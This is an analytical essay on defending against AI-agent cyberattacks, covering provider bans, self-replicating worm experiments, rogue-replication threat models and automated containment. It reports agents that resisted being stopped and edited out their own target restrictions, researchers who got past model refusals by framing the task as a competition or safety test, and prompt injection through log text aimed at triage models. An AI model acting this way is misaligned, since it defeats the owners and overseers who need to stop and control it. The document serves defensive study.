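A banned attacker keeps any stolen passwords and backdoor accounts, along with notes saved outside the provider's systems, and can look for another model. Banning GTG-1002 did not remove the backdoor accounts that Claude had created, so the victims had to find them.

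| Replacement | What the attacker needs | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| A new account, with the same provider or another | A working payment method and perhaps proof of identity | That provider |
| A stolen account or access key | Malware that collects keys, or a seller | The provider or the rightful owner |
| A victim's own AI services | Control of the victim's cloud account | The victim or its cloud provider |
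| An open-weight model | Enough computing power to run it | Whoever controls those computers |

Some attackers have backup models. The attacker who broke into the South Korean banks mainly used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but also ran Claude Code and Grok. If one provider had banned him, he could have continued with the other two unless the companies had shared information about him. Exploit_agent combined leading models with others that ran locally, so no single provider could have stopped it. Talos watched one attacker abandon a model with safeguards and finish the task with an uncensored version.

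Stolen access to AI services is also popular. The National CIO Review reports that malware now looks for settings files containing keys to paid AI services. The intruder who set up AI services in a victim's cloud also tried to get more graphics processors there, which suggests that the intruder was short of computing power. In Unit 42's ransomware case, the attacker used the victim's AI services for the rest of the attack, so the victim paid for them and the traffic blended in with normal use. In such a case, revoking the stolen key would be better than banning the whole account, which could shut down the victim's own AI systems.

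### How much time a ban buys

A ban delays an attacker who has a spare account only for as long as it takes to switch. An attacker who has to use an open-weight model instead can resume work the same day, but with a weaker model. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about as capable in cybersecurity as the best closed models were six to seven months earlier.

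If open-weight models had stayed seven months behind the best hosted models, by June 2026 they would have matched the best ones from November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002's campaign. A similar group could have run much the same campaign on its own computers that summer, where no AI company could see it. In practice the gap may be larger or smaller, because a real attack also depends on the operator's skill and tools.

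A ban therefore helps most against attacks that only the newest models can carry out. Defenders with access to those models get about half a year to find and fix flaws before attackers can find them with an open-weight model. This delay is much less useful to organisations with old weaknesses such as leaked credentials and missing authentication. Britain's cyber agency found that recent attacks exploited such weaknesses, and a model from six months earlier can probably exploit most of them just as well.

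Forcing attackers off hosted models also makes it harder for defenders to learn their methods. Anthropic could describe GTG-1002's methods in detail because the group had used Anthropic's model. If the group moved to a model on its own computers, investigators would have to wait for it to make a mistake, such as leaving a folder open to the public. A provider could watch an account for longer before closing it, but its model would meanwhile be helping to attack victims.

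### Whose attacks get reported

Most of these accounts come from companies that sell security products. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) describes the threat and promotes the company's own AI defence service, and Unit 42 ends its account of the ransomware case by offering help from its own service. Such companies have more reason to emphasise how fast and autonomous the attacks are than to mention agents that got stuck. Their findings can still be true, and government agencies in three countries describe the same increase in speed.

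An AI provider can observe only what people do with its own models. Anthropic could count Claude's actions directly, but it had to estimate how much work GTG-1002 did by other means. If the group also used a second model or did a lot by hand, Claude's true share of the work was below 80–90%. Google also investigates break-ins for clients, so it can describe attacks that used other companies' models.

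Failed attacks are the least likely to be reported. In Switzerland, agents succeeded in four of the five confirmed attacks, but the victims came forward voluntarily. A company whose firewall stopped an agent might not know it was a target. If agents had also failed against 95 companies that reported nothing, their success rate would be 4% instead of 80%. Storm-0940's failed password campaign is public only because Microsoft runs the login system and recorded the attempts.

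The same problem makes it hard to judge how often agents rebuild infrastructure. Several of these attackers were noisy or careless, which is how researchers caught them. A group whose agents moved quickly and cleaned up after themselves would be less likely to appear in any report. Also, in most of these cases, nobody is known to have seized a server during the attack, so it is unclear whether the agents could have replaced one.

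## Laboratory experiments with self-spreading agents

In a laboratory, researchers can record every machine an attack reaches and every attempt that fails, which investigators of real attacks can rarely do. In 2026, two teams recorded the spread of agents that ran on open-weight models and copied themselves from machine to machine. An attack that carries its own model needs no central server that police could seize and no account that an AI company could close. Neither team set out to stop its agents, so the experiments provide much more evidence about how the agents spread than about whether they would survive attempts to remove them.

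### The adaptive worm

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, published in June 2026, reports fifteen runs of a worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The machines imitated a company's Linux servers, Windows computers and connected devices such as printers and cameras. The researchers planted at least one common weakness in each machine, such as an unpatched flaw or a reused password. Each run began from a single attacking machine and lasted seven days without human guidance.

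Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they exploit stops them. This worm used a language model to examine each machine and plan an attack on it. The model was small enough to run on a single data-centre graphics processor (GPU). On average, the worm found the weakness on 31.3 machines, gained elevated access to 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

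Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm could look up published advisories, and 41 of its 67 attempts on these machines succeeded. A company that takes a month to install a security fix would be exposed to such a worm for most of that month.

The model was better at diagnosing a weakness than at exploiting it. The researchers counted 44% of exploitation attempts as successful. Two-thirds of the failures came from faulty code or commands, such as mismatched quotation marks. In another quarter of the failures, the agent knew what kind of flaw to look for but couldn't locate it.

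These failures rarely ended the attack, because other copies tried again and reasoned a little differently each time. On one old Debian server, 35 of 44 attempts failed. The worm skipped machines it already held, so the nine successes probably came in nine separate runs. Retrying had raised the success rate from about one in five per attempt to 60% per run. It helped much less against the hardest target, where only one of 54 attempts worked.

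The worm's repeated attempts would also give defenders plenty to notice. It left new login keys on machines and tried the same passwords on one machine after another. But the researchers had deliberately left out concealment, and a criminal's version might delete the logs.

The worm was also slow, needing hundreds of queries to the model for each target and about five days to reach half the network. In the payroll example, staff isolated the infected machines eleven and a half hours after the first alert, which would have been early in an outbreak like this one. Such worms will spread faster as models and hardware improve.

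### Where the worm's model ran

The researchers argue that their worm has no single point of failure, because any copy on a machine with a GPU can run the model and answer queries from copies on machines without one. The fifteen runs didn't test this because, to save hardware, the researchers ran the model on a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the simulated company. Each copy sent its queries back through the chain of copies that had created it to the first attacking machine, which passed them to the pool, so disconnecting that machine would have cut every copy off from the model.

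The shared pool may also explain why the outbreak grew roughly linearly at first, whereas worms usually accelerate. A growing number of copies had to share the same GPUs. A worm that captured GPUs as it spread might accelerate.

In a separate test, the worm tried to set up its own model on the five machines designated as having GPUs. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, but the researchers had given it the administrator passwords, so it didn't have to break in first. Even if the worm could do both, its copies on the other 28 machines would depend on those five for a model. Defenders could stop those copies from planning new attacks by isolating the five machines and blocking connections to any model outside the network.

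### A clean-up that missed one copy

The closest the researchers came to testing removal was by accident, in a run they excluded from their results. They had mistakenly packaged a file of administrator passwords with the worm. The worm found the passwords, shared them among its copies and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one that still had the passwords, and a second outbreak followed.

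The researchers weren't defending the network and hadn't changed the passwords. If they had changed them, the last copy could still have exploited the planted weaknesses, but it would have lost its fastest way back. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a similar advantage while their stolen credentials still worked.

In two other runs, the worm arranged for a machine to restart it if anyone stopped it, without being told to. It also sometimes edited its own code to remove restrictions, including a list of machines it was not supposed to attack. The laboratory's containment held because the firewall ran on the computers hosting the virtual machines, which the worm could not access. Defenders should likewise isolate an infected machine using controls in the network or at the cloud provider, because the attacker may already control the security software on the machine itself.

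### Copying a complete model from server to server

Earlier replication tests, including *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), gave the agent access to the machine it was to copy itself to. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) made the agent break in first. It had to find a flaw in a website, extract login details for the server, copy a model and its software to the server, and start the model. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered queries.

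| Model running the attack | Model it copied | Successful runs, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (hosted) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 (hosted) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The hosted models copied a Qwen model because they had no access to their own files. Models often refused the task, as the largest Qwen model did in 77 of 124 runs, but Air and colleagues could get around refusals by presenting it as a hacking competition or a safety test. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in only 6% of runs, so the figures in the table are probably out of date.

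The largest Qwen model gained full control of the server in 30 of 47 runs but completed the copy in only nine. The adaptive worm had more trouble breaking in than copying itself, and it copied itself to 88% of the machines it had broken into. The difference is probably because the worm's designers had built tools for copying, whereas Air and colleagues used websites that were easy to break into and left the models to work out the copying. An attacker with good copying tools and easy targets might avoid both difficulties.

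The copies could also carry on the attack. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a server in Canada and, following a single instruction, spread to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Every server had a suitable GPU, and the researchers had planted a flaw in each of the three targets and set up each machine so that the agent could find the next one. In repeated tests with the largest Qwen model, 9% of runs succeeded at the second step of the chain and 6% at the third.

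These rates give a rough idea of how quickly defenders would have to act. A successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If every attempt took an hour, an agent with a 6% chance of success would need about 17 hours on average to produce one new copy, while an open-weight model as capable as Opus 4.6 would need little more than an hour. By the spread threshold, the outbreak would shrink only if defenders removed the average copy in less time than it needed to produce a new one.

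### The "no off switch" argument

Air and colleagues argue that once an agent has left the infrastructure it started on and begun to replicate, "there is no single off switch". The copies form a growing population, spread across machines in many places, that nobody owns or can easily shut down. This assumes that each copy can work without the others and keep finding what it needs to make more.

Each copy in the demonstration worked independently and had a complete model. In most successful runs, the agent copied the model directly from the attacking server, so removing the model from a public download site wouldn't have helped. Agents that use a hosted model, however, have an off switch, because the provider can close their account. The first attacking machine was also an off switch for the adaptive worm during its fifteen main runs.

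A copy that runs its own model needs a suitable computer. The open-weight models in these experiments ran on data-centre or high-end workstation GPUs with at least 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the largest Qwen model took up about 119 gigabytes of disk space. The worm's researchers estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped over four years, most with enough memory to run the worm's model. But Air and colleagues point out that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have a suitable GPU.

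Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a few large data centres contain most of the world's AI computing power. Their owners could search them for unauthorised models. However, a model that took 10,000 GPUs to train may need only a few to run, so such a search would miss copies on small clusters elsewhere. A single company has an easier job because it can list its own GPU servers, limit what they connect to and investigate unexplained heavy use. These measures will become less effective as models shrink, and the two smaller Qwen models that copied themselves may already fit on high-end consumer hardware.

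The copies also need machines they can reach and break into, and both teams supplied these. Air and colleagues think finding suitable GPU servers would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Defenders can make this harder by segmenting their networks so that each machine can reach only the others it needs. Patching a flaw also helps, but it protects a machine only if the machine has no other flaw that an adaptive worm can use.

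The attacks relied heavily on valid credentials. Every website in the self-replication study exposed login details for its server, which real websites rarely do. In the worm experiment, the planned route into eight of the 33 machines involved reusing a password or other credential. Unique passwords would have closed those routes. Resetting passwords during an outbreak would stop copies from using stolen ones elsewhere, but it wouldn't remove copies already running.

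The claim is therefore correct for a population that runs its own models on many owners' machines, but defenders can still contain one by taking away enough GPUs, reachable machines and credentials to bring it below the spread threshold. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) calculates, in a worked example with assumed rates, that isolation and controls on persistence would reduce the rate of spread from 1.092 to 0.381, where the threshold is 1. Eradication is harder because a single overlooked copy can start spreading again.

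Worms that spread through prompts between agents can be blocked in a similar way. In *AgentWorm*, sandboxing the agents broke the infection cycle completely, but none of the real deployments examined had the necessary controls switched on.

### Rogue replication

So far the agents have followed a person's instructions. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considers agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown by themselves. According to Air and colleagues, it defines these agents as a distinct class of threat. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws on METR's work to argue that once an AI can replicate reliably, shutting down servers or monitoring its use of a hosted model will no longer stop it.

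Surviving in the open may be much harder than copying a model in a laboratory. *The AI Risk Spectrum* estimates that survival requires completing tasks that would take a person weeks, whereas GPT-5 succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. But Air and colleagues cite a METR estimate that this length doubles roughly every four months. If that pace continued from GPT-5's release in August 2025, models would reach two working weeks in spring 2027, so they may not fall short for long.

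The UK AI Security Institute reported that no models spontaneously attempted self-replication in its tests, even as their measured ability to do it rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. This is some reassurance about rogue AI but very little about criminals, who can tell an agent to replicate.

### RAND's options of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, assumes a worst case in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and catastrophe is imminent. It examines three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone.

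| Measure | Intended effect | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions at high altitude | An electromagnetic pulse damages the computers and power systems the AI needs | Strong coverage of the contiguous United States alone would take 50 to 100 explosions; buildings shield equipment; other nuclear powers might retaliate |
| Shutting down the internet | Copies can no longer spread or coordinate | Many of the main network operators are abroad; there are more than 1,000 exchange points and many private links |
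| Releasing other AI programs | They compete with the rogue AI for computing power, or find and delete it | The programs don't exist yet and could themselves get out of control |

The most practical way to disrupt the internet might be through the domain name system. Twelve organisations run its root servers, and nine of them have headquarters in the United States. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses instead of domain names. Even a complete shutdown of the internet would only contain the AI. People would then have to remove it from infected machines without using the internet to coordinate.

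Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that prevention therefore matters most. This is reasonable for the scenario, but the paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as network segmentation and cutting power to data centres, which Vermeer considers likely to be critical to an overall strategy. The paper is therefore not evidence that these measures would fail against a criminal's agents on a few hundred known machines. Vermeer also prefers less destructive options where responders can identify specific targets.

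Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to preserve their ability to halt AI development, gives another reason to favour prevention. The largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, and it may be impossible to verify that every copy is gone. This is a serious problem for eradication but matters less for containment, because a stored copy does nothing until someone runs it.

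### What a containment test would need

| Defence | Adaptive worm | Self-replication study |
|---|---|---|
| Network segmentation | None; every machine could reach every other | None between the attacker and its next target |
| Patching | None during the runs | None during the runs |
| Security software | Ordinary logging, but nothing that blocked attacks | None |
| Active responders | None, apart from the accidental clean-up test | None |
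| Isolation from the internet | Yes, to protect the outside world | None; in some runs the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face |

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) comes somewhat closer to testing removal against rebuilding. In one experiment, an automated process periodically scales down the services an agent has deployed. But it does this to reclaim computing resources and, unlike a responder, doesn't search for copies or change passwords.

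To measure containment, researchers would need to test the worm against a defender. They could repeat the 33-machine experiment, isolating each infected machine after a minute, an hour or a day, to find the delay at which the outbreak stops growing. They could then compare isolation with resetting passwords or disconnecting the GPU servers. The worm should be able to hide, and it would have to run its model on machines it had captured, since otherwise a defender could stop it by cutting off the laboratory's own computing pool.

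The network would need well-protected machines and ordinary users, so that researchers could count how many legitimate services the defence interrupted. They would have to inspect the machines directly, as the worm's researchers did, because an agent that controls a machine can alter its logs. They would also have to keep watching after the last visible copy was gone, because the accidental second outbreak came from one process that nobody had seen.

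Fifteen runs would be enough to detect a large effect on the speed of spread, but not to show that a clean-up is reliable. If no copy survived in any of them, the chance of one surviving in a given run could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. To bring that upper limit below 1%, researchers would need about 300 runs with no survivors.

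## Automated triage and containment: trials and field data

Judging by recent figures, defenders have between a few minutes and a few hours to stop an intruder before serious damage begins. Software can act within that time, but it can also disconnect the wrong machine. Whether to let it act without human approval depends on how often it is right and how much harm a mistake does.

### How much time defenders have

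In the fastest quarter of intrusions in 2025, attackers began stealing data within 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes the year before, according to Palo Alto Networks. The figures come from its Unit 42 team's incident response report, so they probably leave out most intrusions that victims stopped by themselves. In the payroll example, an attacker that fast would have been copying data by 03:12, more than five hours before the analyst opened the alert. A night shift would have opened it sooner, but getting permission to disconnect payroll also took hours.

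Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, argues for containment without human involvement. It calls a ten-minute delay within those 72 minutes "a catastrophic surrender of control". That is an exaggeration, since ten minutes is only 14% of that time.

Ten minutes matters more if the aim is to stop the intruder from spreading. CrowdStrike calls the time an intruder takes to reach a second machine breakout time, and AI CERTs cites CrowdStrike's benchmark of 29 minutes. The 27 seconds in the title of OpsAtScale's *Hacking the Agentic Enterprise, 27-second Breakout* is probably the fastest single case. CrowdStrike, which sells software that detects intruders on individual machines, urges customers to test their detection against the 29-minute benchmark.

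Binary Defense's *Attackers Went Agentic First* quotes an even shorter time from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In 2025, the median time between a break-in and the handoff to a second group of attackers was 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. Criminals who specialise in breaking in used to sell the access afterwards, but now they install the second group's malware in advance. Responders therefore shouldn't leave a minor infection until the morning, because a more dangerous group may already be on the machine. The figure doesn't show that anyone explored a network in 22 seconds.

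The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that AI agents in some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. The agents' traffic was noisy enough to trigger alerts, but the FBI warns that their speed leaves defenders little time to coordinate a response.

The 2025 figures don't show that AI is why attackers got faster. Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and it attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. By November 2026, CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving attack agents. Its 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), finds that the agents use familiar techniques faster and against more targets.

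Faster detection alone won't solve the problem. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, quotes Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems: "The decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour." An hour would use up most of the 72 minutes even if the alert arrived immediately.

### How an automated response works

The table follows an automated response to the attack on the payroll server.

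| Step | What the software does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collect signals | Gathers records of logins, new programs and network connections | The attacker disables the monitoring, or chooses a machine that has none |
| Correlate them | Links a new program on the clerk's computer to an unusual login on the payroll server | It links unrelated events, or misses a real link |
| Score them | Estimates how likely an attack is and how much damage it could do | An administrator doing urgent repairs looks like an intruder |
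| Choose an action | Selects "isolate the clerk's computer" from a list that staff have approved | Nothing on the list fits the attack |
| Check side effects | Finds that no other system depends on the clerk's computer, but that tonight's salaries depend on the payroll server | The company's records of what depends on what are out of date |
| Act | Isolates the clerk's computer, disables the account and asks a person about the payroll server | The command fails, or the attacker has already moved on |
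| Allow reversal | Saves the old settings and tells an analyst how to restore them | Nobody notices a mistake until morning |

Attackers can interfere from the start. The FBI described one ARTEX intrusion in which the attacking agents inventoried the victim's monitoring software to find Windows machines that didn't run it. CISA advises copying logs to a separate system that the attacker can't alter and treating disabled security tools as a warning sign.

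Language models are mostly useful for correlation and scoring, because an attack may leave small traces in many places. Elastic, which sells a system that does this, also lists signs that distinguish agents from careful human attackers. An agent may repeat an action that has already worked, or follow a skilful exploit with a command that makes no sense. Elastic recommends using these signs as context for other alerts, not as reasons to block activity.

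Choosing the action needs less intelligence. Many companies already have software that follows a fixed sequence of steps, such as checking a log and then isolating a machine. UnderDefense (2026), a security company, says such software works well against threats its designers expected and fails against others. An AI agent can plan a response to an unfamiliar attack, but staff can't test every plan in advance. UnderDefense also complains that most "agentic" products it sees are old workflow software with a new label.

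### Actions that still work after the attacker changes servers

The choice of action matters particularly when the attacker can replace servers quickly, because some actions depend on the server's address and others don't. Suppose software blocks each new C2 address after ten minutes, and the attacker's agents take five minutes to switch to another. The attacker is then connected for ten minutes out of every 15. Blocking each address after one minute reduces this to one minute in six, but the agents can still use that minute to send instructions or stolen passwords.

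| Action | Effect on an attacker with a new server | How the attacker might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | The stolen password or token fails from every address | Use another credential, or a stolen key that can create new ones |
| Isolate a machine | The machine can't reach the new server either | Use another compromised machine |
| Allow only approved outbound connections | The new server isn't on the approved list | Send instructions through a public service that is on the list |
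| Block an address | None | Switch to a new address |

Revoking credentials works only if it covers everything the attacker can use to make new ones. In the FBI's account, ARTEX agents stole the key that a Windows network uses to issue login tickets. They also forged an administrator token from authentication keys that the victim hadn't replaced, and added their own credentials to existing applications. Software that reset only the affected user's password would leave these routes open.

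Approving outbound connections in advance is easiest for machines with a narrow function. A payroll server may need to contact only a bank, a tax office and a source of software updates. If the firewall rejects everything else, it blocks connections to a new C2 server even before anyone has identified that server. A developer's laptop needs to reach far more places, including the kind of public services that OpenAI's agents used for C2.

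Because C2 addresses change easily, Elastic recommends detecting what an intruder has to do on the victim's systems, such as starting a command shell from a web service, running a program that gathers credentials, and using those credentials to log in from an unfamiliar place.

### Why most alerts are false

Attacks are so rare among ordinary events that even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company records a million events a day, of which 10 are malicious, and its detector catches 90% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day, it flags nine malicious events and about 1,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, and software that isolated a machine after every alert would do so wrongly about 1,000 times a day.

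One remedy is to act only when two different signals agree. If the signals are independent and equally accurate, both flag a malicious event 81% of the time and a harmless event only one time in a million, which leaves about eight true alerts and about one false alert.

However, signals are rarely independent. An administrator doing a harmless file transfer to a new server at midnight may trigger one alert for an unusual login and another for heavy copying. The table shows what happens when some of the first signal's false alarms also trigger the second.

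| Rule for raising an alert | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Two independent signals | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Two signals that share 1% of false alarms | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| Two signals that share 10% of false alarms | 8 | 100 | 7% |

Two signals can also fail together, for example when an attacker disables a monitoring program that both rely on. Elastic therefore suggests pairing records from the machine with the cloud provider's records of who used which credentials. These sources are less likely to be wrong at the same time, although an administrator's midnight job could still look suspicious in both.

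Noisy attackers are easier to detect because catching any one of their malicious events can reveal the intrusion. If an intrusion produces 10 events and the detector has an independent 30% chance of catching each, it will catch at least one 97% of the time. Defenders can therefore use a stricter detector that misses most individual events but raises far fewer false alarms. An attacker who slows down or deletes logs reduces this advantage.

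Elastic, which sells the technology, reports in an article that its own security team used agents to cut the time spent on each alert from 30 minutes to under 3. For the 1,009 alerts above, that would reduce the daily work from about 500 hours to 50, or from 63 analysts working eight-hour shifts to about six. Time saved is a poor measure unless the agents' conclusions are also correct. An agent that dismissed every alert would be fast and right 99% of the time, but it would miss every real threat.

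### A trial of AI agents that plan the recovery

In *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference*, Gao, Chen and Li (2026) tested agents that handle most of the response to an incident. They built a simulated company network with 33 connected components and ran three attacks on it, labelled novice, experienced and expert. The attacks mostly used weak passwords and flaws that had been public for years.

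The system first works out what happened. One agent reads the alerts and proposes a sequence of attack steps. The system then replays that sequence in a digital twin, a working copy of the network, and compares the results with what monitoring recorded on the real network. If they differ, the agent can revise the sequence once.

A planning agent then chooses which component to repair first. For each component, it suggests two next actions and simulates how the recovery might continue after each. Another agent turns the actions into commands, which the system runs in the twin. The system rejects an action if any command in its simulated continuations fails. Among the remaining actions, it prefers the one that leads to the fastest recovery. A component counts as recovered after six stages: containing the attack, assessing it, preserving evidence, removing the attacker, closing the weakness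 and restoring service.

Gao and colleagues compared their system with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows the system's results next to those of whichever model had the highest success rate.

| Attack | Successful recoveries | Planning time | Time to run the commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 90%, against 72% for GPT-5.5 | 80 minutes, against 29 | 44 seconds, against 67 |
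| Experienced | 88%, against 67% for Claude Opus 4.8 | 103 minutes, against 74 | 138 seconds, against 152 |
| Expert | 86%, against 60% for Claude Opus 4.8 | 107 minutes, against 80 | 144 seconds, against 145 |

Testing commands on a copy of the network seems to make the plans more reliable, but it is slow. Running the commands took only 1–2% of the total time, just as acting took only a small part of the 60 hours in the payroll example. In all three scenarios, an attacker who stole data within 72 minutes would have finished before the system's plan was ready.

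Containment doesn't have to wait for the rest of the plan, though. A simple rule could isolate the affected machines within seconds, and the agents could then take an hour or two to plan the repairs. The models that Gao and colleagues adapted for planning are small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so a company could keep its data in-house and avoid the safety filters that blocked Hugging Face's forensic work.

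The success rates don't show that the system could beat an attacker who reacts to its defenses. In the planning model, a component stays safe once the agents have repaired it, so the attacker never breaks in again or opens a new route. Gao and colleagues also judged success with the same kind of digital twin that the agents used to test their commands. A real company's copy of its network would be less accurate, and a command that worked on the copy might fail or interrupt a service on the real one.

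The agent reconstructed some attacks less completely than its recovery rates suggest. After its one revision, it identified an average of 60% of the steps in the novice attack, 87% in the experienced one and all of them in the expert one. A missed step could leave an attacker a way back in. The novice attack may have been difficult because three of its five steps involved guessing passwords on different services, and those steps look much alike in the alerts.

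### What automation did in real attacks

In the FBI's description of ARTEX, the agents tried four methods of reaching domain controllers, the servers that manage logins across a Windows network, and security software on the machines blocked them. Defenders didn't need to find or seize the attacker's server for this to work. The FBI doesn't give a success rate across intrusions, so this is evidence that automatic blocking can work against such agents, but not of how often it does.

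Hugging Face's AI triage also flagged the July intrusion, but the alert apparently failed to reach the on-call team. SANS describes this as a common pattern, in which alerts fire without paging anyone and responders have to act before the analysis is finished. An automatic rule could have isolated the first compromised machine without waiting for the page, but only by relying on the model's judgement.

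Elastic later recreated the Hugging Face intrusion with mock data built from public reports and ran it through its own AI correlation tool, which linked the scattered events into one attack chain. This shows how correlation works, but it is a weak test because Elastic already knew what the attack looked like and didn't have to find it among a real company's ordinary traffic.

### Should software act without approval?

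The argument for acting without approval is that an attacker can do damage while a person decides. Suppose a wrong isolation would do damage C, the attacker would do damage H before a person could decide, and the probability of a real attack is p. Acting at once is worthwhile on average if p is greater than C/(C + H).

Wrongly isolating a clerk's laptop might cost $200 in lost work, while waiting might let an attacker do $20,000 of damage. Software should therefore isolate the laptop if the probability of an attack is above about 1%. For the payroll server, a wrong isolation might cost $50,000 and waiting might allow $200,000 of damage, so the threshold is 20%. An alert with a 7% chance of being real would justify isolating the laptop but not the server.

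The threshold also depends on how quickly people can decide. If an on-call manager always answered within ten minutes and the attacker could do only $10,000 of damage to payroll in that time, the threshold for software to act alone would be 83%. An organisation that can reach its decision-makers quickly therefore needs less automation for its most important systems.

The most obvious objection to automated containment is that it can cause outages. FIR Risk's *The Responder's Report*, a summary of Mandiant's research, describes victims who had to disconnect their own identity providers, the systems that check logins across a company, to stop an attack from spreading. This interrupted the business whether or not the victim paid a ransom. People made those decisions during real attacks, but software that did the same after a false alarm would cause as much damage with no attack to stop.

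Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also doubts that defenders can simply copy attackers' use of AI. Its *One does not simply defend agentically* quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. An attacker can let an agent try something reckless on a stranger's server, but a defender has to keep that server running for people who may never have agreed to let an agent interfere with it. Those people will also want to know who is responsible if it fails.

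Attackers may also trigger a shutdown on purpose. Storm-0940's password campaign in October got into none of the 327 accounts it targeted, but a rule that disabled any account after repeated failed logins could have locked out all of their users. Blocking suspicious login attempts while leaving existing sessions open would have been safer.

An attacker could also manipulate the triage model. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI agents and security, describes how agents can mistake untrusted content for instructions. Triage models are exposed to this because they read logs that contain file names, messages and commands written by the attacker. The attacker could use that text to present the activity as an authorised test.

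A company could allow its triage model to raise an alert's priority but never to dismiss one. That would protect against the model wrongly dismissing a real attack, but it would save much less work, since triage is mostly dismissing false alarms. A better compromise is to let the model dismiss an alert only if a record that the attacker can't edit, such as a signed maintenance schedule, supports the model's explanation. Alerts about the most important systems could still go to a person.

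The response agent also needs limits, because an attacker who took it over could disable accounts or restore a compromised machine. Darktrace, another security vendor, cites 2026 guidance from CISA, the NCSC and their partners warning that agents accumulate privileges and can behave unpredictably. Separating the model that reads the logs from the software that carries out actions would reduce this risk. The model could then request only actions on a short list, whatever text it had read.

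### Approval in advance

CISA advises organisations to decide on containment measures before an attack. It asks them to identify who owns each system and to name people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) also describes advance authorisation as one of the agency's main requests. Under this advice, people still carry out the containment, so it could remove most of the time spent deciding but not the time before someone sees the alert. To contain attacks at night, an organisation with no night staff would have to give the same authority to software.

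Vendors differ on when people must step in. UnderDefense wants analysts to approve every irreversible action. WWT's *The Speed Problem* describes a system that contains attacks automatically but must hand over to people past a set threshold. WWT takes the idea from a 1924 automatic loom that stopped when a thread broke, to avoid producing faulty cloth. But stopping a company's systems can cost far more than stopping a loom, even if staff restart them soon.

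Reversibility is therefore not enough to decide whether software should take an action without human approval. An administrator can reconnect an isolated server in minutes, but doing so won't undo a missed salary payment or a delayed operation. A sensible policy would also consider what depends on the machine and how many machines the software may affect.

| Action | What a mistake would do | Reasonable default |
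|---|---|---|
| End a user's current sessions | The user has to log in again | Software acts alone |
| Isolate one office computer | One person loses some working time | Software acts alone and tells an analyst |
| Isolate a critical server | Many people lose a service | A named person decides, using advance approval |
| Disconnect the identity provider | Most of the company stops work | Senior staff decide, following a plan they have rehearsed |
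| Wipe and rebuild a machine | Evidence and recent data may disappear | A person decides after saving a copy |

Limiting how many machines software may isolate protects against a faulty rule. With a limit of ten an hour, one bad update can't disconnect the whole company overnight. But an attacker who knows the limit could set off alarms on ten unimportant machines and then attack an eleventh. Reaching the limit should therefore page a person immediately, and the most valuable systems should have a separate allowance.

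Automatic isolation can also conflict with Unit 42's advice to contain every part of an intrusion at the same time. Cutting off one machine may alert the attacker, who can then switch to a route responders haven't found. But if the attacker is a fast agent, waiting until every route is found may give it time to create more. In Unit 42's ransomware case, isolating the first machine early might have left responders with fewer recovery channels to find. They would still have needed to revoke the remaining access all at once.

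Some of the most useful preparation reduces the number of urgent decisions. Roth calls his version "defensive minimalism", which means letting attackers reach only what people need to do their jobs. Skilled attackers used to concentrate on valuable targets, but agents make it practical to examine an obscure company's forgotten websites and old code too. Removing an unused system puts it out of attackers' reach with no risk of a false alarm.

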